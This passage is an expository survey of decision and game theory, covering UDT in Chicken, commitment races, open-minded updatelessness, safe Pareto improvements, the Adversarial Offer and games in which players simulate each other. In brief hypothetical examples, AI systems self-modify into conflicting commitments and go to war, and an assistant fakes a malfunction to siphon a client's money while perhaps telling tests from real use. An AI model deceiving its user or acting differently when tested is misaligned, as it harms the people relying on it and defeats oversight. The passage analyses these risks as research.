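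If we treat Brams's ranks as payoffs, swerving guarantees the agent at least 2. Driving straight guarantees only 1, unless the agent can prove that if it drives straight, the other driver will swerve. With that proof, driving straight guarantees 4. The agent therefore swerves unless it has such a proof.

| The other driver's rule | Agent | Other driver | Payoffs (agent, other) |
|---|---|---|---|
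| Run the same program as the agent | swerves | swerves | 3, 3 |
| Never swerve | swerves | drives straight | 2, 4 |
| Swerve, unless the agent would swerve for a driver who never does | swerves | drives straight | 2, 4 |
| Swerve if the agent doesn't | drives straight | swerves | 4, 2 |
| Swerve if it is provable that the agent doesn't | drives straight | swerves | 4, 2 |

When the agent plays against its own program, it can prove that if it swerves, its twin does too, which guarantees a payoff of 3. It cannot prove in advance that it will swerve, because such a proof would also show that the twin swerves, and the agent could then prove that driving straight yields 4. It would then drive straight, contradicting the original proof.

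The third driver looks at how the agent treats a driver who never swerves. It sees that the agent gives way, so it drives straight. Its move depends on what the agent would do in a different game, so nothing the agent does in this one can change that move.

### Crashing on purpose

The participant who proposed this agent had argued that clever opponents could not exploit UDT. UDT swerves for a madman, a driver who never swerves. But if a smart driver becomes a madman because UDT swerves for madmen, UDT's choice also affects the reasoning that led the driver to do so. UDT could "retroactively erase the situation" by deliberately crashing into such drivers, since no smart driver would then choose to become a madman.

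Wei Dai replied that this would require logical updatelessness, which UDT lacks, because the agent would have to ignore its own proof that the other driver won't swerve. He then asked the participant to imagine playing Chicken as a human against the formal agent, which can simulate her. Dai said he would not swerve, for the same reason that the human in the ten-dollar game writes 9. He could not see how the agent would ever carry out the deliberate crash.

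Dai is right about this agent. Its definition ignores how the other driver became stubborn, and driving straight guarantees only 1 against any driver whose move no longer depends on the agent's. An agent that did crash into madmen who were once smart would need to tell them apart from drivers who had always been mad, just as an agent that refuses high demands in the ten-dollar game must find out why a human is stubborn.

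The participant accepted that Dai's human would win, but pointed out that she must assume Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Otherwise the agent might falsely prove that she will swerve, and drive straight into her. Since the agent cannot prove the consistency of its own axioms, the human in this respect predicts the agent better than it predicts itself. The weak predictor in Slepnev's version of Drescher's problem needs a similar assumption.

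Dai had also raised a problem with thinking longer, separate from exploitation. An agent that thinks for a long time can become too hard for others to predict, and so miss a chance to cooperate with them or take advantage of them.

### When both drivers want to go first

Demski's post is mainly about games in which both players are updateless. Against an opponent that updates, a UDT agent has an advantage. It can commit to driving straight, or to not giving way to bullies, and an opponent that can work out this policy has to adapt. In Demski's terms, the UDT agent decides "before" its opponent in logical time, meaning that the opponent takes the UDT agent's policy as given, even if the UDT agent decides later by the clock.

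An ideal UDT agent wants the option of moving first in every game. Demski thinks deciding earlier is never worse, as long as the agent can choose to wait and decide later. The agent also wants to know how everyone else will respond to its decision. If two such agents meet, each tries to work out the other's behaviour as a function of its own, but neither wants to learn anything that would make it give way. Demski describes the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

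Choosing policies rather than actions does not help the agents. As Demski puts it, they are like people deciding on actions late, except that they have more options and less time to think. The policy must also be simple enough for the other side to predict, or it won't influence anyone.

The underlying problem is equilibrium selection. Chicken has one equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and another in which the second does, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one rather than the other. In most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium, they learn what to expect from each other through repeated play, real or imagined. But this learning is a form of updating, at least on the results of one's own reasoning.

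Repetition also makes new equilibria possible. By the folk theorem, repeated play can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including some that are bad for everyone. Players who learned about each other through repetition could cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they could also get stuck in a much worse equilibrium.

Demski argues that even agents that reason by proof can be seen as learning. FairBot is a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if it can prove that the other program cooperates. One can calculate what such programs do in a series of rounds, counting a statement as provable in a round if it was true in every earlier round. FairBot then cooperates until the other program first defects, and defects from then on, which is the strategy known in repeated games as Grim Trigger. Demski presents the comparison as an intuition rather than a proof.

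UDT 1.1 lets copies of one agent coordinate because they all start from the same prior. Separate agents have no particular reason to share a prior. People often have similar expectations, but only because they have spent a long time learning about the same world, and an updateless agent sets aside that kind of learning.

In the comments, Slepnev argued that there is no best player of games with several players, because the best way to play depends on who else exists. Demski did not think this settled the matter, since no strategy is best in every environment for a lone agent either, but decision theory can still identify the best strategy given what the agent believes. He wanted something equally satisfying for games. One reply was that game theory doesn't depend on how the players reason, and applies even to lizards with several competing mating strategies. On this view, game theory limits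 what any decision theory can achieve, and a player can't escape a bad equilibrium alone, however well it reasons.

Demski still thought it wise to be updateless about ordinary empirical facts. He suggested that agents might *learn* to behave updatelessly in the problems where UDT does well, without keeping a fixed prior.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) turned this into a more general worry in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He considers "consequentialists", a term he uses more narrowly than usual for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care, for example, whether someone else's bad behaviour led to their current options.

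Such agents are "bullies" because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating. They are also "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless doing so would hurt their reputation too much. An agent gains by committing itself when it faces a coward, and by doing so first when it faces a bully. If two of these agents play Chicken, the first to throw out their steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If they are dividing a pie, the first to make a binding demand can get most of it.

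The order of these commitments again depends on each agent's subjective timeline, not on clock time. Each agent learns about the others and makes choices along its own timeline, and it gives way to any commitment it has learned about by the time it chooses. It therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about what the others might do. Adopting an updateless decision theory is one way to do so, and Kokotajlo compares it to making a bundle of commitments at once.

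The danger is that two agents may each commit without knowing what the other has done, like drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Good intentions are not enough to prevent this. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems think about commitment races and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

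The two solutions are standard proposals for a fair bargain, but they can conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob have $10 to divide and get nothing if they disagree, and Bob may keep at most $5. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them the same fraction of the most they could get. Ann could get up to $10 and Bob up to $5, so she gets about $6.67 and he gets about $3.33. If Ann insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob on the Nash solution, they demand about $11.67 between them, and each thinks the other is the bully.

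Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make such a stupid commitment, because the race encourages them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be wise, when they know less than they will later. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either end the game or let the pot grow. Both benefit if the game goes on, but each would like to end it just before the other does.

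Another objection is that threats and costly fights are rather rare among people. Kokotajlo thinks this may be because people find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she could not credibly commit to doing so. An AI system might only have to alter its code to bind itself. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he could not make the resolution binding.

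Kokotajlo was not certain the problem was a big one, although by September 2020 he considered it one of the most important things to think about. In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent could avoid others' influence by not simulating them until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might prevent disaster when two commitments overlap slightly.

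### Revising a commitment

An agent that commits early may not have thought of some of the possibilities that matter. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) examines this problem with a version of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees its move before making her own. A normal predictor foresees how she will respond and chooses its best move accordingly. If she would drive straight even after seeing it drive straight, it swerves.

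There may also be "crazy" predictors, which drive straight whatever Alice's policy is. She gets 0 if she drives straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it drives straight, and −10 if they crash.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive straight | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if the predictor drives straight | −1 | −1 |

If the prior probability of a crazy predictor is $c$, always driving straight has an expected payoff of $-10c$, and the other policy has a payoff of −1. Alice should therefore be willing to swerve if $c$ is greater than 1/10.

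Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to always driving straight, sure that the predictor will swerve. Instead it drives straight at her, and she realises only then that it might be crazy. If she is *closed-minded*, she ignores this and keeps to her plan. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start if she had thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best with that prior.

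Seeing the oncoming car only makes Alice aware of a possibility that her prior should have included. Unlike in ordinary updating, she does not treat the car as evidence that the predictor is crazy, and she still drives straight if her revised prior for $c$ is below 1/10.

A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If it knows that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can drive straight to make her think of them. She then gets −1 from a predictor that would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues also define a version of open-mindedness that avoids this, in which Alice keeps her original policies whenever revising them would make her exploitable. In this game, she would then always drive straight and crash into any predictor that really was crazy.

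Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version. If Alice now believes that $c$ should have been 20%, always driving straight has an expected payoff of −2, and being willing to swerve has a payoff of −1. By her own current standards, she should accept being exploited by the normal predictors to avoid crashing into the crazy ones.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, one reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that Alice gives up no expected value in the relevant sense, because she revokes the commitment only after becoming aware of opponents her original calculation left out. This is a good defence of her choice, but it does not end the race, because an agent that can gain by acting crazy before its rivals have thought of crazy opponents still has a reason to move first.

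Demski later came to accept this approach. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) begins with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega makes repeated requests based on a single coin toss.

### Back to ordinary Chicken

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) accepts that open-minded updatelessness may prevent careless commitments, such as those made by an agent that has never heard of some reasonable bargaining solution, but he does not think carelessness is the fundamental problem. If two updateless agents refuse to take account of each other's demands, they are "basically back to playing a game of simultaneous Chicken", in which neither driver knows what the other will do.

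Ordinary game theory already covers that situation. With Brams's ranks as payoffs, a driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability $p$ expects $4p+(1-p)$ from driving straight and $3p+2(1-p)$ from swerving. Driving straight is better if $p$ is above one half. If both drivers put the probability at 60%, both drive straight and crash. Each made the best choice given their beliefs, and UDT gives them no reason to hold the same beliefs, let alone correct ones.

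DiGiovanni makes a similar point about policies like Yudkowsky's rule for refusing unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Such a rule avoids conflict if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side chooses its best response to the rule. But an agent that follows the rule deliberately makes its policy independent of the other side's demands, and it can't be sure that the other side hasn't done the same.

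A commenter defended a rule of this kind in 2026, and DiGiovanni agreed that it would be irrational to threaten someone known to follow such a policy. But the other agent may have committed itself earlier, when it expected a different policy.

He also doubts that everyone would agree to Yudkowsky's procedure for disagreements about fairness, in which each side makes offers that are a little worse for both until they can settle. Suppose one player is confident that the other will back down without the procedure. Agreeing to it would make a disagreement less harmful, which might encourage the second player to demand more, so the first may refuse. The second could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

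DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm. Fair demands are less risky because more kinds of agents accept them, and he thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But he claims that neither intelligence nor UDT guarantees they will.

### Conditional commitments

A commitment can be conditional on what the other side has committed to. Such commitments can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma if the players submit programs that can read each other's code. A program written by the economist Preston McAfee cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else. Followers of CDT can use it too, since submitting a program is an action with ordinary causal effects.

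Conditional commitments don't work as well when the players want different outcomes. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. If both assistants choose Slot 1, the first person gets 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and Slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, neither person gets anything.

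Suppose each person expects the other's program to insist on its owner's favourite slot, but to give in to a program that can never give in. Each person's best reply is then to submit a program that always chooses their own favourite slot. If both people reason like this, one program chooses Slot 1, the other chooses Slot 2, and the meeting does not take place. Either person could have submitted a program that read the other's code and adapted to it, but both were confident that the other's program would give in.

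DiGiovanni and colleagues propose *renegotiation* to limit the damage. Each player chooses a default program as before and puts it inside a larger program, which works as follows:

1. Check whether the other player's program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, follow the default.
2. Work out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, do what the defaults would have done.

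In the meeting example, both programs might propose Slot 3 whenever the defaults choose different slots. The players would then get 1 each instead of nothing.

This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if nobody can end up worse off, whatever strategies the players started with. Two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery for it, with each country's odds equal to its chance of winning the war. They only have to agree on a less destructive way of reaching the result they would have had anyway, not on what would be fair.

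The players also need a reason to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will be willing to use some renegotiation program if players prefer to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff, and are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to. Under similar assumptions, each player will accept renegotiation that guarantees them at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome (one that allows no Pareto improvement). This is about what a player would get by giving in completely, so agreeing to it doesn't weaken their position.

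The value of this guarantee depends on the game. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are Slots 1 and 2, and the lower payoff in each is 1, so each player is guaranteed 1, the same as they get from Slot 3. In Chicken, with Brams's ranks as payoffs, each driver is guaranteed 2, compared with 1 from a crash. In the ten-dollar game, one efficient outcome gives all ten dollars to the other player, so the guarantee is $0, the same as if they had failed to agree. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that in any game where the players' interests partly conflict, the players can have beliefs that leave them with no more than the guarantee, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

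Their results assume that the programs can read each other's code perfectly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can verify only afterwards. In some cases they give efficient methods for determining whether a safe Pareto improvement exists, and in others they show that the question is computationally hard.

### The timing of safe improvements

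*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), sets out what remains unsolved. It begins with two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each takes a while to verify what the other has done, both may make the demand before finding out that the total is 120%.

A safe improvement would make the resulting conflict less harmful, but this could encourage the systems to demand more, much as insurance can make people less careful. A system might therefore take part only if it is confident that the other's demands would have been the same without the improvement. DiGiovanni considers two definitions of this condition. The first is that a system's demands must not depend on whether the other side takes part, and the second is that they must not depend on whether the system *expects* the other side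 to take part. He has not settled whether the second is necessary.

Another type of safe improvement, the surrogate goal, goes back to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent adds a goal it did not previously care about, and becomes as willing to make concessions to protect it as to protect its original goals. Someone who wants to threaten the agent can then threaten the new goal instead. The threat is just as likely to succeed, but if the agent refuses and the threatener follows through, the damage is to something the agent did not originally care about.

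DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements without any special effort, but he sees ways they could lose the opportunity. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first does not yet care about the surrogate goal, so it has nothing to lose if those demands provoke threats against that goal.

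## Games in which prediction earns money

In the ten-dollar game and in Chicken, the predictor loses because the other player can count on it to adapt. A predictor does better against someone who ignores the link between their choice and the forecast. It can also do better when the players would refuse to deal with each other unless one could check what the other was going to do.

### The Adversarial Offer

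*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who profits from predicting her customer. She offers him two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. They both believe her prediction is right with probability 75%, and he has no coin or other random device she could not predict.

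If he buys a box, it contains $3 only if she predicted wrongly. Her expected profit on the sale is therefore

$$\$1-0.25\times\$3=\$0.25,$$

and the buyer expects to lose the same amount. Yet a follower of CDT, who ranks actions only by what they cause, buys a box. He cannot affect yesterday's prediction, so he estimates what is in the boxes without taking his own choice into account. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities he gives to her having predicted that he would buy box 1 or box 2, and $p_0$ the probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money with probability $p_0+p_2$ and box 2 with probability $p_0+p_1$. Since the three probabilities add up to 1,

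$$(p_0+p_2)+(p_0+p_1)=1+p_0\geq 1.$$

At least one box must therefore have a probability of one half or more, so it seems worth at least $1.50. Buying it for $1 seems to yield an expected profit of at least 50 cents.

The buyer regrets the purchase as soon as he has paid. He now knows which box he chose, so he gives it only a 25% chance of containing money and values it at 75 cents. He could foresee this regret, but under orthodox CDT it doesn't count as a reason to decline.

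A follower of EDT declines, because buying a box would be evidence that the box is empty. A UDT buyer compares policies, taking into account that the forecast varies with the policy. "Buy box 1" and "buy box 2" each have an expected payoff of −25 cents and "buy nothing" has a payoff of zero, so he declines too. The seller may predict this buyer just as accurately, but she then puts $3 in both boxes and sells neither. She keeps her money and gains nothing from her forecast.

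A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem gets less money than a one-boxer, but he can say that he did as well as he could with the boxes he faced. That defence is harder to make here, because the buyer could have kept his dollar. The seller also has a motive to look for such buyers, whereas nobody profits from setting up Newcomb's problem.

### A certain loss

In a second version, the buyer loses money for certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. He cannot commit on Monday to any choice on Tuesday.

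A follower of CDT knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance. He treats that purchase like any other future event and expects it to cost him 25 cents. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, meaning a series of deals that guarantees a loss. The fault seems to lie with Tuesday's reasoning, because even a follower of EDT would pay on Monday if she knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday.

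One might object that a bookmaker in a genuine Dutch book should know no more than the customer. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer by having a third party make the forecast, fill the boxes and hand them to the seller. The seller never looks inside, so she knows no more about the contents than the buyer does, but she still earns 25 cents per sale. The forecast has to be accurate, but she can profit without knowing it because the contents of the boxes depend on it and the buyer leaves this out of his calculation.

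### Can a follower of CDT escape?

The seller needs very little accuracy to make money. This weakens the objection, which a defender of CDT could raise, that a real follower of the theory would be too hard to predict. If the seller is right 55% of the time and uses $2.10 instead of $3, the buyer still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more. She pays out an average of $0.45\times\$2.10$, or 94.5 cents, for every dollar she takes. Most people are more predictable than they would like to be, even when it costs them money. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

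The buyer would do better to choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller could not predict. He would then find money at least half the time and make an average profit of at least 50 cents. But CDT gives him no reason to prefer the coin. Under CDT, tossing it is at best as good as picking a box outright, and an extra cent in one of the boxes may be enough to break the tie. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if he tosses one. He would then lose about $1 by tossing it, so he goes back to choosing without it and she profits again.

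Another defence is that a person can reasonably disagree with his earlier self. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines him, a follower of CDT would pay to bind himself to one-boxing, but afterwards he two-boxes, because the examination ends his influence over what is in the box. A follower of EDT makes a similar switch when both boxes are transparent and he sees what is in them. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already made her prediction by then. The buyer simply treats a choice differently when he is making it now.

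One could also argue that CDT was never meant for such cases and so shouldn't be judged by them. Oesterheld and Conitzer say little against this, except that the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best.

A defender could instead modify the theory. Under one proposal, a choice is acceptable only if it still looks best to someone who knows he will make it. None of the buyer's three options passes this test. If he knows he will take box 1, box 2 looks better, and if he knows he will decline, both boxes probably contain $3, so buying one looks better.

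Another proposal is that the agent follow the policy CDT would have committed to before the first decision. This avoids paying the 20 cents on Monday, since buying nothing is a better policy than paying to cancel. It doesn't help in the original offer, where the first decision comes after the forecast, so the buyer still treats the forecast as fixed and buys a box. The proposal also makes trivial decisions matter. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans his brain on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. He one-boxes because his first decision came before the scan, but he would have two-boxed if he hadn't had the peppermint decision to make.

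The modification that works best gives the buyer several sets of probabilities instead of one. In one set, box 1 is probably empty, and in another, box 2 is. If he judges each option by the set that is worst for it, he declines to buy but still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and it is hard to see how to defend the orthodox version against it. But someone who mainly wants to defend two-boxing can still do so by dropping the assumption that an agent has one precise probability for every event.

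### Paying to see the other player's move

The buyer loses what the seller gains. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a wider class of games, including some in which both players gain when one can predict the other.

They start with any game in which player 1 chooses an action $a$, player 2 chooses an action $b$, and the payoffs are $u_1(a,b)$ and $u_2(a,b)$. Player 1 then gets one extra option, $S$, which is to pay a cost $c$, find out what player 2 is going to do, and give the best reply. If $\text{br}(b)$ is player 1's best reply to $b$, the payoffs from simulating are

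$$u_1(S,b)=u_1(\text{br}(b),b)-c,\qquad u_2(S,b)=u_2(\text{br}(b),b).$$

By simulating player 2, player 1 learns player 2's exact move, even if player 2 chooses it by tossing a coin. Player 2 either does not know whether player 1 has simulated or cannot react to the simulation.

Newcomb's problem resembles a game of this kind in which the predictor always simulates. In these games, though, the simulator has its own interests and decides whether the forecast is worth paying for. The model also assumes that a simulator always gives its best reply, which rules out policies like refusing any demand above $5 in the ten-dollar game.

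### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If Bobble cooperates, they make a $50,000 profit and split it equally. But Bobble could have instructed the assistant to fake a malfunction and siphon off all $150,000. Bobble therefore shares some of the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in isolation and find out what the assistant will do. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

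| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Bobble would defect if Alice trusted it, so she walks out and neither earns anything. With the last row, there is an equilibrium with simulation in which both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. Alice wouldn't always simulate if Bobble always cooperated, because once she was sure of its cooperation she could save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and then Bobble would want to defect.

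Cooperating earns Bobble 25 whether Alice trusts it or simulates first. If she trusts blindly with probability $t$ and otherwise simulates, defecting earns Bobble an average of $150t$. The two are equal when $t=1/6$, so Alice simulates five times out of six. Now let $d$ be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice is indifferent between trusting and simulating when

$$25(1-d)-100d=25(1-d)-7,$$

which gives $d=0.07$. On average, Alice makes $16,250 and Bobble makes $25,000.

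Alice gains indirectly, because Bobble would defect more often if she couldn't check its move. Bobble defects 7% of the time, so finding out its move saves her $7,000 on average, which is exactly what the programmer charges. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the average saving equals the price of simulating in every equilibrium in which the simulator simulates some of the time but not always. Alice would have made the same $16,250 by trusting Bobble every time, as long as it still defected only 7% of the time. Bobble ends up with more than Alice, although she is the one who can predict.

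The original outcome is still an equilibrium. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, the programmer isn't worth the fee, and she walks out. Simulation makes cooperation possible here but doesn't guarantee it. Alice also needs to be sure that the code she tests is the code she will deal with, and that the assistant can't tell a test from a real transaction.

### When simulation helps and when it harms

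Making simulation cheaper does not lead Alice to use it more. For any cost $c$ between 0 and 20 (thousand dollars), there is an equilibrium in which she simulates five times out of six. That rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and it stays the same because Bobble's payoffs do not depend on her costs. Bobble instead defects less as the cost falls, with probability $c/100$, and Alice's average payoff is $25-1.25c$ thousand dollars. At a cost of $1,000, Bobble defects 1% of the time and Alice makes $23,750 on average. Above $20,000, simulation is never worth paying for.

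Kovařík and colleagues show that all simulation games have a similar pattern. The equilibria can change abruptly at only a finite number of costs. Between one such cost and the next, the simulator's equilibrium strategy can stay the same while the simulated player's probabilities change linearly with the cost.

If the cost of simulating is high enough, player 1 never simulates and the game is the same as before. If someone pays player 1 to simulate, it always does, and player 2 becomes the leader because player 1 will see and respond to whatever player 2 chooses. Simulation thus gives player 2 the power to commit, which explains the main theorem about when both players gain.

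The theorem applies to *generalised trust games*. In these games, if player 2 could commit to an action and player 1 could see it before responding, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation is cheap enough, such a game has an equilibrium in which player 1 sometimes simulates and both players do better than they could have without simulation. (The proof assumes that player 2 never depends on how player 1 chooses between equally good replies.)

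In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the option to simulate never makes the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off. Suppose two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, player 2 pays player 1 a dollar, and otherwise player 1 pays player 2 a dollar. Without simulation, player 1 loses 80 cents on average. By simulating player 2, player 1 wins every time and makes $1 minus the cost of simulating, so simulation is worth buying at any price below $1.80.

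In other games the simulator can lose, even if simulation is free and optional. In the next table, the simulator chooses the row and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better than Right for the column player whichever row the simulator chooses. Without simulation, the column player chooses Left and the simulator chooses Down, which gives the simulator 2 and the column player 1. But a column player who expects the simulator to see the move can choose Right. The simulator's best reply is then Up, which gives it 1 and the column player 2. If simulation is free, this is a second equilibrium. If someone pays the simulator to simulate, it is the only equilibrium. Like Brams's omniscient being in Chicken, the simulator then does worse because the other player expects it to predict their move.

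Cheap simulation can even hurt both players. Suppose player 1 proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. Player 2 would keep its share in an account with a four-letter password. Player 1 could try to guess the password and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison, with a payoff of −999. Player 1 therefore leaves the account alone if it can't simulate player 2, and the business goes ahead. If it can, it is able to learn the password and raise its payoff to 200. Doing so is worthwhile for player 1 if the simulation costs less than 100, so player 2 turns down the proposal and both miss out on 100.

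Sometimes an intermediate cost of simulation gives the best outcome. Kovařík and colleagues show this by combining the joint business with a version of the number-guessing game. Alice first decides whether to deal with Bob. If she does, he chooses either the joint business or a guessing game with 150 at stake, which she is almost certain to lose unless she simulates him. If simulation is free, Bob walks out, because Alice would rob him in the business and win the guessing game. If it is too expensive, Alice walks out, because she expects him to choose the guessing game. At a cost of 101, simulating is worthwhile to avoid losing 150 but not to steal an extra 100. In the resulting equilibrium, Alice simulates a quarter of the time and Bob nearly always chooses the business. She earns almost 100 on average and he earns 75.

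Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining whether simulation will help is computationally hard for arbitrary games. But for games without coincidences among the payoffs, finding all the equilibria when simulation costs little takes only about as long as reading the payoff table.

### Randomisation as a defence

Player 2 cannot hide a move in these games by randomising, because simulation reveals even the result of a coin toss. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) weaken this assumption in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. Bob, as Player 2, chooses a robot to play for him. The robot can use randomness that nobody can predict, so Alice can find out only the probabilities with which it will act.

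In rock-paper-scissors, a robot that plays each move a third of the time is safe, because learning the three probabilities does not help Alice. The same defence works in the number-guessing game. If player 2's robot picks each number with probability 10%, player 1 goes back to losing an average of 80 cents and has no reason to pay for a simulation.

In a trust game, though, the defence hurts the player who uses it. In this version, mutual cooperation gives Alice and Bob $20,000 each. If Alice trusts a robot that defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains the same amount. Simulating costs her $2,000. The arrangement unravels as follows:

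1. Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after seeing the probabilities.
2. He can repeat this reasoning until the robot cooperates with probability 100/120, or about 83%. At that point, trusting the robot is worth exactly nothing to Alice on average. The $2,000 doesn't stop her from trusting it, because she has already spent the money.
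3. Alice foresees that she will not recover the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate.
4. If she doesn't simulate, Bob's best robot is one that always defects, so she walks out.

Walking out is therefore the only equilibrium, as it would be without simulation. Bob would like to promise not to use the randomness, but he can always gain by using a little of it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulating probabilities cannot make both players better off in any game where the simulated player sees the other's move before acting. The trust game counts as such a game because Bob's choice matters only if Alice trusts him.

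Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust Bob *partially*. Suppose she can keep some of her money out of the robot's reach, and the robot cannot tell that she has done so. They then make $10,000 each if it cooperates, and she loses $25,000 to Bob if it defects. If the robot cooperates with probability $q$, full trust is at least as good for Alice as partial trust when

$$20q-100(1-q)\geq 10q-25(1-q),$$

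which requires $q$ to be at least 75/85, or about 88%. If Bob's robot is any less reliable, Alice switches to partial trust after simulating, and his average payoff falls from about $29,400 to about $11,800. That stops him from lowering $q$ any further. At 88%, Alice makes an average of about $5,900 from trusting the robot fully, so she can afford to pay for the simulation.

In equilibrium, Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates 9 times out of 29 and otherwise trusts partially. After the simulation fee, she makes about $3,400 on average and he makes about $17,200. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps both players in a broad class of games like this one, provided that Bob gains enough from full trust. Simulation can also help when the players must both trust each other and coordinate on one of several deals.

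Randomisation can also protect both players. In the joint business, player 2 can let a random generator choose the password. By simulating player 2, player 1 then learns only that every password is equally likely, so there is no danger of theft and player 2 can accept the proposal. Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to construct a game in which both players gain if Alice can find out Bob's probabilities, but not if she can find out his exact move.

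### Players who simulate each other

If two programs each begin by running the other, neither ever finishes. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a solution that also uses randomness. Oesterheld's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates immediately with probability 1%. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates immediately, and all the programs above it copy that move. With the payoffs used earlier, each side gets 2. If one side submitted a program that always defected, the other side's program would cooperate only 1% of the time. The defector would earn an average of 1.02, so neither side gains by submitting it.

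*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) compares such a chain of simulations to a repeated game. The innermost program plays the first round, and each later program sees only the round before its own.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) shows that a different arrangement, in which the players watch the same simulation, is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, so the two have the same equilibria. Before they move, the players have a probability $p$ of seeing a simulation of themselves playing the same game. The simulated players have the same chance of seeing another simulation before they move, and so on until the chain ends. Nobody can tell whether they are in the real game or a simulation.

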